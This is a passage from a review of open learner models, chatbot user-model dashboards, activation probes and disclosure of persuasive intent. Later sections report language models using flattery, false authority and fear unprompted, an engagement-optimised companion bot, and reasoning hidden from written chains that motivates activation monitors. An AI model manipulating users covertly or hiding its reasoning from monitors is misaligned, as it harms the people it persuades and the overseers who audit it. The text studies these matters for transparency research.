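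Kerly and Bull measured the accuracy of the children's self-assessments by how closely they agreed with the program's, and did not check the final self-assessments against a separate test. This is a weakness because a child who gave in to the chatbot to end the argument would have counted as having improved. The chatbot also made giving in easy. When it found a disagreement, it told the child that the two of them still needed to resolve it, and the first option it offered was for her to change her belief to match the program's assessment. Kerly and Bull themselves write that the chatbot "persuades" children to challenge their beliefs.

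The children may have been right to change their minds. The program based its ratings on their answers, and four broad levels of knowledge leave little room for small errors. The program could also change its rating. In one conversation that Kerly and Bull reproduce, the program rates a child's knowledge of evaporation as low and the child rates it as moderate. The child asks for more questions and gets two right, and the program raises its rating to good. The child then raises her own rating to good as well, so she influenced the program but also came to think more highly of her knowledge because of two questions.

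The experiment shows that a short conversation about a learner model can bring children's self-assessments much closer to the system's estimates. Whether this makes the self-assessments more accurate depends on how good those estimates are.

### Seeing how classmates are doing

About half of the models in the review by Bodily and colleagues let students compare themselves with peers or with a standard set by the teacher. In *Supporting knowledge monitoring ability*, Somyürek, Brusilovsky and Guerra tested the effect of adding peer comparison in two University of Pittsburgh courses, one on Java programming and one on databases. Some students saw a grid of coloured cells showing their own progress on each topic. Others also saw the class average and could open an anonymous ranking with their own position marked.

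Before and after the semester, the students took a test and said for each question whether they could solve it. They also estimated what percentage of the class had scored lower than they had. Both groups became better at judging whether they could solve a question, but only the students who had seen their classmates' progress became better at judging their rank.

The first result is weaker evidence for open models than it seems. Every student had an open model, so the improvement could have come from a semester of the course. The second result is believable and not very surprising, since the display had shown these students roughly where they stood.

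Using the system was optional, and the researchers also excluded anyone who solved fewer than five problems from the analysis. On the database course, this left 12 of the 49 students who saw only their own progress and 31 of the 53 who also saw the class's progress. The two groups analysed may therefore have contained different kinds of students. The imbalance also suggests that seeing the class's progress made students use the system more. This could help them learn, but the effect does not depend on whether the model describes them correctly.

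### Errors planted in the model

One reason to open a learner model is that learners can correct it. Bull writes that learners "do appear able to recognise information they regard as an inaccurate representation", and calls this essential for negotiation. The best way to test this is to put errors into a model and see whether learners object.

Britland studied 20 students at the University of Birmingham. All had passed a first-year course in the programming language C and were now in their fourth year or studying for a master's degree. They answered multiple-choice questions on six topics. For each topic, the program then displayed a sentence beginning "You believe", with a five-point scale from "believe" to "not believe". Students could move the point on the scale freely and open a page of learning material on each topic.

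The program made two changes to each student's model without telling them. It displayed a misconception on a topic where the student had shown knowledge, and the correct belief on a topic where the student had shown a misconception. Both errors were at the extreme of the scale, so fully correcting either one meant moving the point four places.

Fifteen students at least partly corrected the misconception that the model falsely attributed to them. Eight moved it the full four places, six moved it three, and one moved it two. No student corrected the model's false statement that they knew something.

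The two errors also differed in when and where they appeared, so the results don't establish that people reject insults and accept compliments. The program inserted the misconception as soon as it had enough answers to model the student, but inserted the false knowledge only after the student had answered questions on all six topics. Britland indicates that the misconception came near the start and never names the section that held the false knowledge, but the tables of results allow a good guess. For 17 of the 20 students, the recorded correction of the misconception is the same size as their edit to section 1, which suggests the misconception was there. Every section except section 6, the last one, was edited by at least one student. If the false knowledge was in the same place for everyone, it must have been in section 6.

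Students might then have missed it because they had lost interest. Britland says that they edited the early sections more, and the average size of the edits does fall from 2.95 places in section 1 to 1.0 in section 5 and zero in section 6. These averages are misleading, though, because edits in opposite directions cancel out. The number of students who edited each section gives a clearer picture:

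| Section of the model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who edited it (of 20) | 16 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

As many students edited section 5 as section 2, so if boredom was the cause, it must have set in very suddenly. Timing could still have contributed, because the second error appeared when students had finished most of their work. Only 5 of them opened the learning material for the last section, compared with 13 for the first. Britland recommends repeating the experiment with the topics in two different orders, which would largely settle whether timing played a part.

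A better explanation is that many students treated the sentences as a test on C rather than as descriptions of themselves. Of the 51 edits in the table, 48 moved the model towards the correct answer about C. A student who edits this way will remove a misconception wrongly listed in her model and leave knowledge wrongly listed there, even if she doesn't remember her answers. She will also remove misconceptions she really has from the model.

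The students' other edits fit this explanation. Fifteen of the 20 (not quite the same fifteen) edited their models to show more knowledge than their answers supported. On average, the students' answers showed knowledge of 2.15 of the six topics, but their edited models showed 3.85. One student went from one topic to five. Because students also changed true entries, their corrections to the false misconception are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they first appear.

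Some of these edits may have been honest. Seventeen students opened the learning material, and one commented that it had allowed them to edit the model to show their new understanding. Britland suggests that students may also have learned from the knowledge the model falsely attributed to them. A student who reads that she believes a correct statement may recognise it as correct and start to believe it, which would make the entry true. Britland didn't test the students again, so nobody knows how often this happened or whether it lasted.

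An earlier study that Britland worked on found the same difference between the two kinds of error. Bull relies on that study, among others, for the view that letting learners edit a model can make it more accurate. Together, the two studies support the narrower claim that students often object when a model records them as holding a belief they can see is wrong. Neither study shows that students can recognise an entry that overrates them.

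Students don't always inflate their models when they have the chance. Nothing depended on the model in Britland's experiment, and the researcher was in the room, so some participants may have been trying to impress. A paper included in Britland's thesis describes two studies of editable models in normal use. In one, 135 students made very few edits over two terms. In the other, the model counted for 5% of the course mark, and only one of 18 students edited it to show unverified knowledge before the deadline. These results suggest that few students would cheat, but they offer less reassurance that students would correct flattering errors. The researchers planted none, and a student who rarely edits her model will leave such errors in place. Children may be more inclined to edit upwards. In a study of 110 pupils aged 10 to 12 that Bull describes, they tended to raise their recorded knowledge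 and not to lower it.

Negotiation could catch some of the errors that learners let pass. Mr Collins has students rate their confidence, so if it overrated a student who felt unsure, the disagreement would be visible even if she never complained. But this works only if she rates herself lower than the program does. Eleven of Britland's 20 students overestimated how good they were at C, and if a program overestimated them too, there would be no disagreement to discuss. EER-Tutor's tests have a similar gap, because the program sets one only when a student disputes an entry.

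The experiments with CALMsystem and with planted errors suggest that an open model can change what learners believe about themselves, and that learners are poor at correcting its errors when those errors flatter them. Maya would probably protest if her tutor wrongly told her that she added the bottoms of fractions, but if it wrongly told her that she understood common denominators, she might be pleased and then be unable to follow its next hint.

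## Showing chatbot users what the system infers about them

Maya's tutor keeps its estimates of her in a separate record, which both her skill meter and the teaching strategy use. Anyone who wants to see what the tutor has inferred about her knows to look in that record.

A chatbot built on a language model has no such record unless its designers add one. The model turns the conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers to work out the next word. If a voter writes that her mother lives on a small pension, this changes the activations and may change the reply. The chatbot may in effect treat the voter as middle-aged and short of money without recording either.

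Designers who want to show users what a chatbot has inferred about them can ask the chatbot, try to read its activations, or display any notes the system has saved. Asking is the easiest method and probably the least reliable. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which language models gave convincing but spurious explanations of their own answers. Designers could also look at the chatbot's written reasoning, but it may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

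### Reading a user model from activations

Chen and colleagues tried to read a chatbot's activations. Their prototype dashboard, TalkTuner, shows what LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, appears to have inferred about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It was the first chatbot dashboard of this kind that researchers tested with users.

To find these inferences, the researchers needed conversations with users whose characteristics they already knew. No suitable collection existed, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user assigned a characteristic, such as being a man or a child. As a check, they had GPT-4 infer the characteristic from the conversation. Its answers matched the assigned characteristic in 88% of cases for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It couldn't infer education unless the imaginary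 user stated it.

The researchers then added an unfinished sentence to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last word, which gave them 5,120 numbers per layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, p = σ(x · θ). Here x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, and σ is a function that converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that best separate, for example, conversations with men from the rest.

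The probes worked well on conversations that were not used to train them, which shows that the activations contain the information but not that the chatbot uses it. A probe's weights define a direction, for example from "not male" to "male". To test whether the chatbot uses the information, Chen and colleagues added a multiple of that direction to the activations in ten of the model's layers while the chatbot was answering. They used 30 questions per characteristic, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, with the activations shifted in opposite directions. GPT-4 then judged which answer went with which kind of user, and would have been right half the time by guessing.

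The researchers also trained a second set of probes, which they called control probes. These used the activations at the end of the user's own last message, where the model is getting ready to answer, and left out the added sentence. They were slightly worse at reading a characteristic but better at changing the answers:

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
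| Reading probes: correct readings | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probes: correct readings | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading probes: successful changes to answers | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes: successful changes to answers | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Some of the changes went beyond tone. When the researchers asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. At least one answer was wrong, and a user who saw only the second could not have known that her apparent socioeconomic status had affected it.

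### What people did with the dashboard

TalkTuner displays the most likely value for each user characteristic beside the chat, with its confidence as a percentage. Every characteristic starts as "unknown". A user can pin one, for example by setting "male" to 100%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. Because users can set values directly, TalkTuner is an editable model rather than a negotiated one.

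Chen and colleagues asked 19 people to plan a trip, an exercise routine and an outfit for a birthday party. Each person used a plain chatbot, one with the display, and one with the display and the controls. After six turns of conversation, the display was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average.

Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that it was so accurate. However, the sample was too uniform to test accuracy well, because all 19 participants had degrees and 17 were between 18 and 34. If the other two were under 65, a display that always showed "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right 86% of the time.

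Over all turns, including the early ones when the system had little information, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. With 8 men and 11 women, that gap could be due to chance, but some of the women voiced frustration, and one said she felt a little offended at not being understood.

Five participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred, and seven worried about privacy. Participants still wanted to see the user model, rating their interest at 6.11 on average on a seven-point scale, and they rated their interest in the controls at 6.00. One woman said that if the model was always there, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it.

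The controls also helped people discover bias. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, often by changing a characteristic. One man had asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he lowered his socioeconomic status. Three participants got more detailed answers with gender set to male than with it set to female. Another participant got better answers after she pinned "male", and said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her profile. An accurate display without controls would probably not have shown her that the answers differed.

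Ten participants trusted the chatbot more when the display was right about them. This is understandable but risky, because a chatbot that has correctly identified a user as a young woman with a degree may tailor its advice better but could still be wrong about flights, and a campaign chatbot with an accurate picture of a voter is better equipped to persuade her. Participants who found stereotypes in the answers often lost trust, which seems more justified.

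The study's most useful observation is that the display can be wrong about a user and still correctly show how the chatbot is treating him. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases. In one, the display showed a man as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Researchers who study open learner models mostly ask whether an entry describes the learner accurately. Someone who wants to know how a chatbot is influencing her also needs to know whether the chatbot is acting on that entry.

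### Turning activations into sentences

Probes can find only what their designers look for. TalkTuner has no probe for worrying about one's mother, so its dashboard would leave out what matters most about the voter. A newer method has no fixed list of characteristics. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so it favors including "the user is probably a nurse" if that helps the second copy. The descriptions revealed users' gender or occupation when the context implied them.

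A voter could read such a description without technical expertise. But training rewards the match, not the truth of each sentence, so a false sentence can survive if it doesn't worsen the match. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer they come from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check the findings in their case studies. Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it out.

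Some false descriptions are acceptable in a monitoring tool, because an engineer can investigate before anyone acts on them. A user who reads that a chatbot has inferred she is depressed has no engineer to check the description, and she may be hurt by an inference the chatbot never made. For now, these descriptions seem better suited to auditors than to a user dashboard.

### What chatbots save about their users

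Saved notes are much easier to show, because they are already in words. ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about a user and draws on them in later conversations. Users can review, change and delete these notes. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT can save a note because the user asks it to remember something, or save one unasked because a detail might be useful later.

ChatGPT saves far more memories without being asked than at a user's request. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular users who had obtained their ChatGPT data under European data protection law and donated it to research. The researchers searched the messages that led to 2,050 memory entries for terms such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since a request like "from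 now on, keep your answers short" contains none of those terms. Even so, most people's lists must consist largely of things they never asked ChatGPT to keep.

About half of the entries (52%) described the user's mind, including feelings, wishes, plans and beliefs. One example was a fear of failure in major career decisions. GPT-4o labelled 28% of the entries as containing personal data as the law defines it, and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, most often about health. Both percentages are rough, because GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average. OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks.

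Dash and colleagues also found that 84% of the entries were based directly on what the user had said, so the list is a fairly faithful record of the conversations. This doesn't show whether the entries affect later answers, or whether other information about the user does.

Many users don't know enough about chatbot memory to look for the list of what the chatbot remembers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT. Some believed that the chatbot forgot everything when they started a new conversation. Others thought their conversations went into the training data and might reach other users. Even an AI researcher in the study had never used the memory feature.

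When asked, these users said they wanted something close to Kay's scrutability. They wanted to approve notes before the chatbot saved them, edit and delete them, limit what the system could use them for, and see and control what it had inferred. Their worries included profiling and unwanted persuasion. The later section on consent covers which inferences people accept.

A list of saved notes also reaches the user only after she has given the information away. Dash and colleagues therefore built a tool that predicts what a message would reveal, warns the user before she sends it and suggests another wording. In their tests, more than 94% of the reworded messages prevented the sensitive inference while keeping the meaning of the request.

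### Language models as learner modellers

Tutors built on language models raise the same problem for Maya. Such a tutor can discuss fractions with her and appear to follow her progress without keeping any estimate of what she knows. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined about 88 studies of these tutors and found an explicit learner model in only 20. In 14 of those, the tutor used the learner model to choose what to do next. In the other six, learners shown the model would have seen an assessment that did not affect the teaching. Only nine studies had a learner model that affected the teaching, an explicit teaching policy and a measured outcome.

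Designers can connect a language model to a learner model that students can see. *Expert Cognition Dashboard* (2026) mentions OLiMent, which links a conversational agent to an open learner model to help learners understand and assess their learning goals. Long before language models could hold a conversation, CALMsystem did something similar for primary-school children.

It would be simpler to have the language model estimate the learner's knowledge itself. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on records from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform. It compared a language model, Llama 3 8B, with deep knowledge tracing, which uses a small neural network trained on students' sequences of answers. Each system had to predict whether a student's next answer would be right, based on their earlier ones.

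Each system's score is how often it gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Deep knowledge tracing scored 0.83 and the language model 0.69, which rose to 0.77 after nearly 198 hours of further training on the same kind of data. The language model's estimates also often moved in the wrong direction, for example down after a right answer. Bayesian knowledge tracing can also raise its estimate of a pupil's knowledge after a wrong answer. A designer can identify the learning rate as the cause, but nobody could give Maya a similar explanation for Llama's estimates.

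The test did not suit the language model, however, because the input listed quiz numbers, skill names and whether each answer was right. Maya's 2/5 would have appeared only as "incorrect", although a language model's main advantage as a learner modeller should be its ability to interpret such an answer. Llama 3 8B is also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models may do much better. The result is therefore weak evidence of what language models can do, though it is a good reason not to assume that a fluent tutor is tracking what a pupil knows.

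Hooshyar and colleagues describe an experiment closer to real tutoring, in which Borchers and Shou gave 75 scenarios from an existing tutoring system to three language models, including GPT-4o. The scenarios included the problem, the student's right and wrong steps, the hints and the skills involved. Borchers and Shou removed one kind of information at a time and measured whether the replies changed. Only removing the student's wrong steps made a clear difference. If one of these tutors had shown Maya a list of her skills, the list could have been accurate even though those skills had almost no effect on the replies she got.

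### The faithfulness test

A displayed model counts as disclosure only if it drives the system's behaviour. A user can check this by changing an entry, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the answers change as she would expect. Adak and colleagues recommend the same check for tutors, where changing the learner model should change the teaching.

Suppose Maya's tutor shows that she probably adds the tops and bottoms of fractions separately. If her teacher replaces this entry with one saying that she can't find common denominators, the next exercise should be about common denominators. If the tutor still asks whether 2/5 is larger than 1/2, the original entry was probably not why it asked that question. A chatbot can word its answers differently even when nothing has changed, so the teacher would need to repeat the comparison several times. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem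 by having the model always choose the most probable next word.

TalkTuner's display wrongly showed the man as female, but it seems to have passed this test. A memory entry could record his gender correctly and still fail the test if it made no difference to any answer.

The test is harder to run when the same information appears in several places. Suppose the campaign chatbot shows the voter the entry "worries about pensioners" and she deletes it. If the next message still opens with the exemption for pensioners, the entry may have had no influence, or the chatbot may have inferred the worry again from her earlier message about her mother. A fair test would remove that message too. Whichever explanation is right, she would be wrong to think that deleting the entry had changed how the campaign addressed her.

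One solution is to make the displayed text the chatbot's only source of information about the user. In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read a long history in pieces and condense it into a readable memory of at most 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model then answered new questions from that memory alone. It correctly answered 55% of questions about preferences that simulated users had revealed only indirectly, compared with 37–48% for leading models of 2025. In this case, using a memory that users could inspect did not make the answers worse.

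Even when users can read a chatbot's memory, they can't see what the model infers from it. Jiang and colleagues found that the leading models did worse when users' preferences went against the stereotype for people like them, which suggests that the models were filling gaps with assumptions about groups. If a voter's memory contains only "retired nurse", a chatbot might still assume that she has little money, and the memory would contain no entry about this that she could correct.

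Checking a model's internal representations after a user edits their profile can't replace checking its answers. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) studied a recommender that works from plain-language user profiles. Editing a profile shifted the model's internal representation of the user. But when the researchers sorted 1,500 users into groups by these representations, the groups reflected the wording of the profiles and matched the users' favourite genres no better than chance. A shift in the representation therefore doesn't show that the model has captured a change in the user's taste.

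Displays based on activations have another problem, because the best direction for reading a characteristic may not be the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found this mismatch in all three models it tested. In one of them, Gemma, a direction for truthfulness was nearly useless for separating true statements from false ones, scoring 0.596 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, yet pushing the activations along it still changed the model's behaviour.

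TalkTuner uses reading probes to infer a characteristic and separate control probes to change it. So when a user pins "male" and gets a different answer, she learns that the control works, but not that the percentage on her screen influenced the earlier answer. Chen and colleagues got better evidence by pushing activations along the reading probes' own directions, which succeeded in 80–93% of cases. But this shows only that the characteristic can change an answer, and the push may have been stronger than anything in an ordinary conversation.

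*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, November 2026) describes a hypothetical application, Latent Mirror, that would let users test for themselves how a chatbot's inferences about them affect its suggestions. In the paper's example, a user asks why her assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and short walks. Latent Mirror searches the model's activations and her past conversations, and reports that the assistant may have inferred a chronic illness from a symptom she once mentioned in passing. She can then suppress the inference and compare the new suggestions with the old ones.

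The example resembles Kay's story of Jane and the dolphin films, but Jane's newspaper had kept its evidence, while Latent Mirror would have to reconstruct it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that current methods might produce explanations that the model's computation doesn't support. The user can guard against this by comparing the suggestions before and after she suppresses the supposed illness. If they stay the same, she has reason to doubt the explanation. Huang and colleagues also warn that the knowledge that lets her inspect the inference could help a company tailor advertisements to it.

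A display can pass the faithfulness test and still be incomplete. The voter's worry about pensioners might drive the chatbot's messages, while her name or spelling, which the screen doesn't show, also affects them. Finding such omissions requires reversing the procedure, by keeping every displayed entry the same and varying something else. For hiring software, Huang and colleagues suggest comparing two résumés that differ only in one suspicious detail, such as the name of a university. Someone could likewise send the campaign chatbot identical messages under different names. The voter can't easily do this herself because she sees only the messages addressed to her, so researchers or regulators with access to the system would have to do it.

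## Proposals that AI systems disclose persuasive intent

Even from an accurate display of the chatbot's user model, the voter wouldn't learn that a campaign is using her worry about pensioners to win her vote. Since the 1990s, some writers on persuasive software have argued that its makers owe people this kind of information too.

### The disclosure principle and its exception

In *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999) set out eight principles for software built to change attitudes or behaviour. One is that creators should disclose their motivations, methods and intended outcomes, unless this "would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal".

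The list includes motivations because people can seek the same outcome for very different reasons. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander imagine three people who each try to persuade a stranger to eat more fruit and vegetables. One wants the stranger to have a better life, another has to earn money for the family farm, and the third hopes the stranger will eat a bad piece of fruit and fall ill. If they disclosed only the intended outcome, their disclosures would be identical. In the voter's case, those trying to win her vote could be people who care about public transport or the company that expects to run the buses.

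The exception exists because some methods work only if people don't notice them. People might distrust a health program, even if its advice was good, as buyers distrust a used-car salesperson.

The problem with this exception is that it fits best where the influence depends most on concealment. It also lets the creators decide whether they qualify. The bus campaign presumably believes that its goal is ethical. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing a chatbot's aim and method cut its effect roughly in half, so the campaign could claim the exception on the grounds that disclosure weakens persuasion.

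One of Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's own examples is a good test of the exception. Every year they asked students to invent designs with troubling implications, and one of these was My Secret Pal, a doll that tells children its secrets so that they will tell it theirs. Parents can then search a record of what their children said and use it to take better care of them. That goal is ethical, and few children would confide in the doll if they knew its purpose, so the design seems to meet both conditions.

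Their other principles give only some grounds for objection. They call for close scrutiny of technologies that pass personal information to a third party, but not a ban. They also propose a golden rule that creators should never try to persuade people to do anything the creators themselves would not consent to be persuaded to do. But many parents would consent to being persuaded to talk about their worries. They would object to the trick, which the rule as worded does not cover because it concerns only what people are persuaded to do.

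Another of their examples doesn't need the exception. An electronic baby that cries at night is meant to discourage teenagers from becoming parents early, and it disrupts their sleep just as much when they know its purpose.

Later writers have disagreed about how far a good purpose can justify hiding persuasive intent. *Perceptions of Ethics in Persuasive User Interface* reports that Leth Jespersen and colleagues want persuaders to make their intent clear, while Barral and colleagues accept even subliminal persuasion if it is consistent with the person's own goals and intentions. This condition is stricter than requiring an ethical goal, because it depends on what the person herself wants. The paper notes that Barral and colleagues do not say how a designer could know what she wants.

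### Profiles of what works on a person

The campaign chatbot's record of what the voter cares about helps it choose topics, and a persuasion profile would help it choose how to discuss them. Kaptein and Eckles (2010) define a persuasion profile as a collection of the expected effects of different influence strategies on one individual, and they examine the ethics of such profiles in *Selecting Effective Means to Any End*.

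Suppose the chatbot tries several appeals on the voter over a few weeks. It tells her that transport economists back the measure, then that most of her neighbours do, then that there won't be another chance to vote on it for ten years. If she responds well only to the message about her neighbours, the chatbot raises its estimate of how well that appeal works on her and uses it more often. This is much like knowledge tracing, except that the chatbot estimates what persuades her instead of what she knows.

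Kaptein also co-founded a company that worked on this idea. On the blog of the marketing firm Cardinal Path, mstraker (2013) describes a webinar in which Kaptein explained how a website shows each visitor different content, depending on which persuasive strategies have worked best on that visitor.

A persuasion profile is the nearest commercial counterpart of a learner model, but it differs in ways that make disclosure more important. Maya's learner model is of little use outside fractions, whereas a persuasion profile can serve any end, as the title of Kaptein and Eckles's paper suggests. A profile built by a bookshop could later help a political campaign. Kaptein and Eckles also argue that a system that uses these profiles need not reveal that it is adapting to people, and is usually less effective if it does. A music service, by contrast, can advertise its personal recommendations. If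 the chatbot told the voter that it was quoting her neighbours because she tends to follow them, she might begin to question how much they know about buses.

A campaign that records which kinds of appeal work on a person can't honestly describe its method as "facts and studies". It would also have to disclose that it keeps this record, and whether it got any of it from someone else.

### Whose aim it is

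*Persuasive Computers*, an early paper on the subject, distinguishes a computer's persuasive aims by whether they come from the people who made it, people who give it to someone else, or people who adopt it to change themselves. Maya's tutor has one aim from its designers and another from the teacher who assigned it. If an adult chose the same program to relearn fractions, the main aim would be her own, and she would hardly need to be told about it.

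Chatbots based on language models are harder to describe because much of their behavior comes from training rather than from instructions for a particular conversation.

An operator, such as the bus campaign, is whoever sets up a chatbot for a particular use. The campaign can truthfully say that it has instructed the chatbot to persuade people to vote for the measure, and an auditor can check that statement against the written instructions.

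Those instructions may not specify the method, however. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, cite research in which language models told only to be persuasive used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority without being told to. If the bus campaign leaves the method to the program, a truthful disclosure has to include that fact. The campaign is still responsible for any appeals to fear, even if it never asked for them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss the view that pursuing an aim while being reckless about the means can be manipulation even without an intent to manipulate.

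Developers may have trained in an aim that no operator knows about. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft Asia originally created and explicitly designed to optimise the number of turns per conversation. According to an in-house study, its conversations averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people. Its makers could truthfully disclose that they designed it to keep people talking, which would be more useful to a lonely user than a reminder that Xiaoice is an AI.

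Training can also encourage influence the developer did not intend. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if it increases the system's reward during training. One way to look for such incentives is to draw a causal diagram and check whether any path runs from the system's actions to its reward through the person's beliefs or feelings. For a chatbot trained on users' ratings, one path might run from a flattering message to a pleased user to a high rating.

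An incentive to change people's beliefs isn't necessarily bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trained to order maths exercises so that pupils learn more has such an incentive, and would be useless without it. A system may also have the incentive but not act on it, because it had too little data or training to learn how. A developer who knows only about the incentive can truthfully say, "We trained this model on users' ratings, which can reward flattery," but would need further evidence to say that the model flatters people.

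Language models also pick up habits from their training text without anyone choosing them. Burtell and Woodside give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. When asked what cold weather tells us about global warming, it answered that global warming is a hoax. Someone might have believed this, but as in the case of LaMDA and Blake Lemoine, there was no persuasive intent to disclose.

It can be hard to tell a habit like this from something more like a plan. Carroll and colleagues count a system as having intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about whether it has a mind. They suggest adapting a test by Kenton and colleagues, which checks whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If auditors find that the campaign chatbot frightens voters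 about their relatives, they could run it with simulated voters who become less supportive when frightened. If the chatbot learns to stop, it was probably using fear to win votes, but if it continues, the fear is more likely a habit.

In either case, a truthful disclosure would report what the auditors found, for example that the chatbot raised fears about relatives in 12 of 100 test conversations. The campaign shouldn't say that the chatbot isn't trying to frighten anyone just because nobody told it to.

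Disclosure can also come from a source other than the persuader. Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies during the conversation and identifies the hidden incentives they may serve. Their prototype grouped 17 tactics into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. Users could open a flagged message to see which words had triggered the label and how those words might affect them. One person who tried it had felt pushed by the chatbot without knowing how, and said the labels made this clearer.

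An interface of this kind could warn people about tactics that no operator would admit to or know about. But the researchers gave the chatbot its hidden objective themselves, so their experiment couldn't show whether such an interface would detect a tendency that nobody had written down.

These difficulties limit how far any disclosure can reduce covertness, which Carroll and colleagues define as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. She might not know that a system is operating, how it makes decisions or how its developers trained it, and Carroll and colleagues find it unclear which of these matters most. The campaign's instructions probably matter more to the voter than the details of training, while the training aim matters more to a Xiaoice user. The developers of either system may also be unable to disclose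 why it behaves as it does in some cases, because they can't explain it themselves.

### What the law and developers require

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires disclosure of identity. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), users must be told of the "artificial, non-human nature" of what they are dealing with by the first interaction at the latest. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a vague reference to an "assistant". The Convos demonstration bot, which called itself a digital assistant, would therefore have needed a clearer disclosure in Europe.

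The Commission thinks one prominent notice will usually be enough, but expects reminders in riskier situations. Its examples include chatbots that talk to children, give financial or health advice, or act as companions, but not political persuasion.

The guidelines require AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as managing correspondence or negotiating contracts, to disclose the person they are acting for as well as their own identity. A program that texts voters for a campaign could plausibly count as an agent, and voters would then learn whose program it was. They could often guess its aim from that, but the campaign wouldn't have to state the aim or disclose its method.

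Messages that a person properly reviews and sends don't need a notice if that person is the main participant in the conversation. In the LearnLM trial, a teacher checked every message to pupils, so the organisers of a European version might not have to tell pupils about the AI.

Article 50 requires a chatbot's provider, usually the company that developed it, to disclose that the chatbot is an AI. This works because the developer knows that from the start. But a persuasive aim may come from a campaign that writes the chatbot's instructions months later, so an extension of Article 50 to persuasive intent would have to bind the campaign too.

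Article 5 of the same Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act was final, recommends using incentives, intent and covertness to identify purposeful manipulation, which would separate systematic patterns from chance behaviour. Article 5 might not protect the voter from a message that plays on her fear for her mother, because a vote for a bus tax isn't obviously a significant harm. Disclosure is no defence where the ban does apply, and the Commission stresses that complying with Article 50 doesn't make a system lawful.

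Other European rules come closer to requiring disclosure of an aim. Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to be identified as such and to name their sponsors, in addition to the targeting information described earlier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think this would be a better model for chatbots than rules on labelling AI content. In commerce, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already treats hiding a commercial intent as misleading if the intent isn't apparent from the context. Ordinary shopping labels may not be enough for chatbots, though. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that people rarely detected a chatbot's attempts to steer them towards sponsored products.

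American advertising law partly relies on people recognising persuasion for themselves. Burtell and Woodside note that the Federal Trade Commission doesn't evaluate "puffery", such as the claim that a product is the best ever, presumably because customers know how advertisers talk. Customers may take the same claim more seriously from an assistant they trust. Disclosing the assistant's commercial aim would be one way to help them recognise the persuasion.

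Developers have also published norms for their models. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes a rule of thumb similar to the disclosure principle: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, prohibits models from ever steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own.

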